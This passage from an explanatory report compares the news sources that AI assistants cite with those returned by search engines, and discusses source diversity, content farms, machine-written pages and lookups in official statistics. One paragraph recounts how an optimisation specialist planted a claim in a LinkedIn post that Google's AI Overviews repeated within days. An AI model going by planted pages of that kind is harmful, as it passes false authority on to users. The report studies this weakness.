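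Every model gave local users less domestic news, but results for the other three groups were mixed. Even for local users, most of the foreign news was already in the search results, where foreign outlets made up 58.7%. In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from the other search engines' by more than 20 points, so the choice of search engine mattered more there than switching to a typical chatbot.

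Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system returned the same outlets. For two answers i and j, with sets of outlets Sᵢ and Sⱼ, the chance that an outlet picked at random from each is the same one is

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

Suppose two answers use four outlets each and have one in common. If you pick one outlet at random from each answer, the chance that they match is 1/16. The researchers averaged this chance over all pairs of answers and divided 1 by the result to get the "effective number" of outlets. If every pair were like the example, the system would have 16 effective outlets, however many different outlets it named. The table gives the figures for questions about the same country.

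| User | Average of the search engines | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 40.9 | 16.1 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 18.4 |
| Diaspora | 40.3 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 17.4 |
| Tourist | 74.1 | 13.0 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 38.7 |
| Foreigner | 83.2 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.6 | 34.7 |

For questions in English, all four models drew on fewer outlets than any of the search engines. For questions in the local language, Grok roughly matched the search engines' average, and Claude gave local users a wider range of outlets than Google did (29.2 against 24.3). The low figures for GPT-4o mini may partly reflect the method, because the researchers could see only the sources it cited but counted every page the other models retrieved.

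Some events were only loosely domestic. One question about Venezuela concerned an American judge's ruling on deportations from Texas, for which a Texas newspaper would be the local source. Such questions lower the domestic share for both search engines and models, so they probably do not explain the gap between them. The study also classed outlets by home country, so a domestic newspaper that reprints an agency dispatch counts as domestic, and African newspapers print a lot of agency copy.

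The models were small or early versions, and newer ones may choose sources differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the study in Africa. In Latin America, countries with more websites under their own domain, such as Brazil's .br, generally had a higher share of domestic news. If that holds elsewhere, Chad would have a lower share than Kenya or South Africa.

### Weak pages among the citations

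Content farms do not seem to fill the gap that local sources leave on humanitarian subjects. Multilateral and local organisations supplied 74.3% of the citations in Ochiel's study, so farms supplied at most about a quarter, and probably far less, since the rest presumably includes foreign charities and news outlets. Travel may be different, because the UN publishes a great deal about wars and famines but very little about hotels, where farms have more to gain. Nobody appears to have counted which sources assistants cite on travel in Africa.

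Free access may explain part of the UN's lead. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI systems rely on outlets that publish a lot, have a global audience and are free to access, while many leading newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. It reported "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses it collected, but its definition includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) had a narrower focus and found that 8% of chatbot responses referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites and 5% repeated disinformation. In most of those cases, the chatbot flagged the source as unverified or disputed.

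That study attributes the failures to data voids, topics on which reputable information is so scarce that poor pages dominate the search results. Many African subjects could be data voids.

Filling a data void on purpose can be easy. Felix Norton, who works in generative engine optimisation (SEO aimed at AI answers), jokingly announced on LinkedIn that "Felix Norton is the leading expert" on the subject in South Africa. Three days later, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, repeated the claim and cited the post, according to allAfrica's *We Worried AI Would Make Things Up* (2026). This is one anecdote from someone who sells the service, but it is plausible, since few other pages would have answered that question. A filter for spun or recycled pages would not have caught the post, because its text was original.

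Some assistants are probably more exposed to this trick than others. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that social platforms supplied 8.5% of the sources in Google's AI Overviews but only 0.1% of those in ChatGPT's search. ChatGPT took 27.3% of its sources from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google. ChatGPT's mix of sources offers some protection from LinkedIn jokes, but it relies more on works such as Wikipedia, where people outside Africa have written most of the text about the continent.

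Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, provide the best count of machine-written pages among citations. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different sources. They could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram labelled about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

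The true figure is probably higher than 16%, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as producing AI slop. It made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people. Correcting for these error rates raises the estimate to about 23%. That is still below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages in Common Crawl. The gap may mean that search engines rank AI-written pages lower, although the two studies used different definitions and periods.

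Some of the AI-written sources were on American government sites and in the Times of India rather than on content farms. Two-thirds of the websites with any AI-written source had only one, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking a few sites.

Allaham and Diakopoulos removed every question about places outside the United States, so none of this covers questions about Africa. They explained that they lacked the local expertise to judge sources for other regions. Questions about obscure places would probably lead an assistant to little-known websites more often, and most of the AI-written sources were on such websites.

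Assistants can also cite a copy instead of the original. CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested AI search tools' news citations. According to eWeek's summary, the tools invented links, credited articles to the wrong publisher, and linked to syndicated or plagiarised versions. If an assistant links to a London site that copied a Nairobi reporter's story, the reader gets the local facts but the reporter gets no credit or visitors. A count like Ochiel's would then miss a local source that the assistant had in effect used.

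### Looking up official tables

For statistics, a developer can have the assistant consult an official database instead of the open web. A content farm cannot outrank a table that the software reads directly. But a question such as "What share of people in Chad have electricity?" still has to get through several steps:

1. The assistant must recognise that the question needs the database and not its memory or a general search.
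2. It must pick the right country, indicator and year. A figure for households on the grid differs from one that also counts solar panels.
3. The database must hold the value in a form that software can read, which rules out many tables inside PDF reports.
4. The assistant must copy the number correctly and give its year, or say that no figure exists.

If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the whole chain works 81% of the time.

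The closest test, in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025), used documents rather than tables. The software drew on more than 1,100 documents about 13 disasters and conflicts, from vetted sources such as ReliefWeb, the UN's library of humanitarian reports. About 86% of the extracted answers were relevant, but citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support the text they accompany, was a little above 76%. Vetting the sources keeps out content farms, but the model can still cite the wrong document for a claim.

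Language can cause further mistakes. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered questions from news documents in five languages. Accuracy was 61.6% when the researchers translated the documents into English and 57.6% when they did not. Accuracy may drop more for someone who asks in Hausa about a report that Chad's government published in French, since the experiment did not include Hausa.

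An official figure can also be old or wrong. A population total may be a projection from a census held decades earlier, and a government at war has reasons to undercount its dead. The assistant should therefore give the date and origin of a figure, along with any rival estimates.

Tables also do not show which hotel is open or why a town holds a festival. Answering those questions requires local pages that a search engine can find. Ochiel recommends that local organisations publish evidence in forms that are easy to find and attribute, that international bodies link to the local research they use, and that AI companies check whether their systems keep surfacing the same few providers. Ochiel does not want a quota for local citations, because humanitarian information must be accurate and current.

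Database lookups would probably raise the share of citations that go to multilateral organizations, even when they made the answers more accurate. If an assistant takes Chad's electricity figure from the World Bank, the citation counts as multilateral, although Chad's statistics office may have run the survey. Citing that office as well would let readers find the original.
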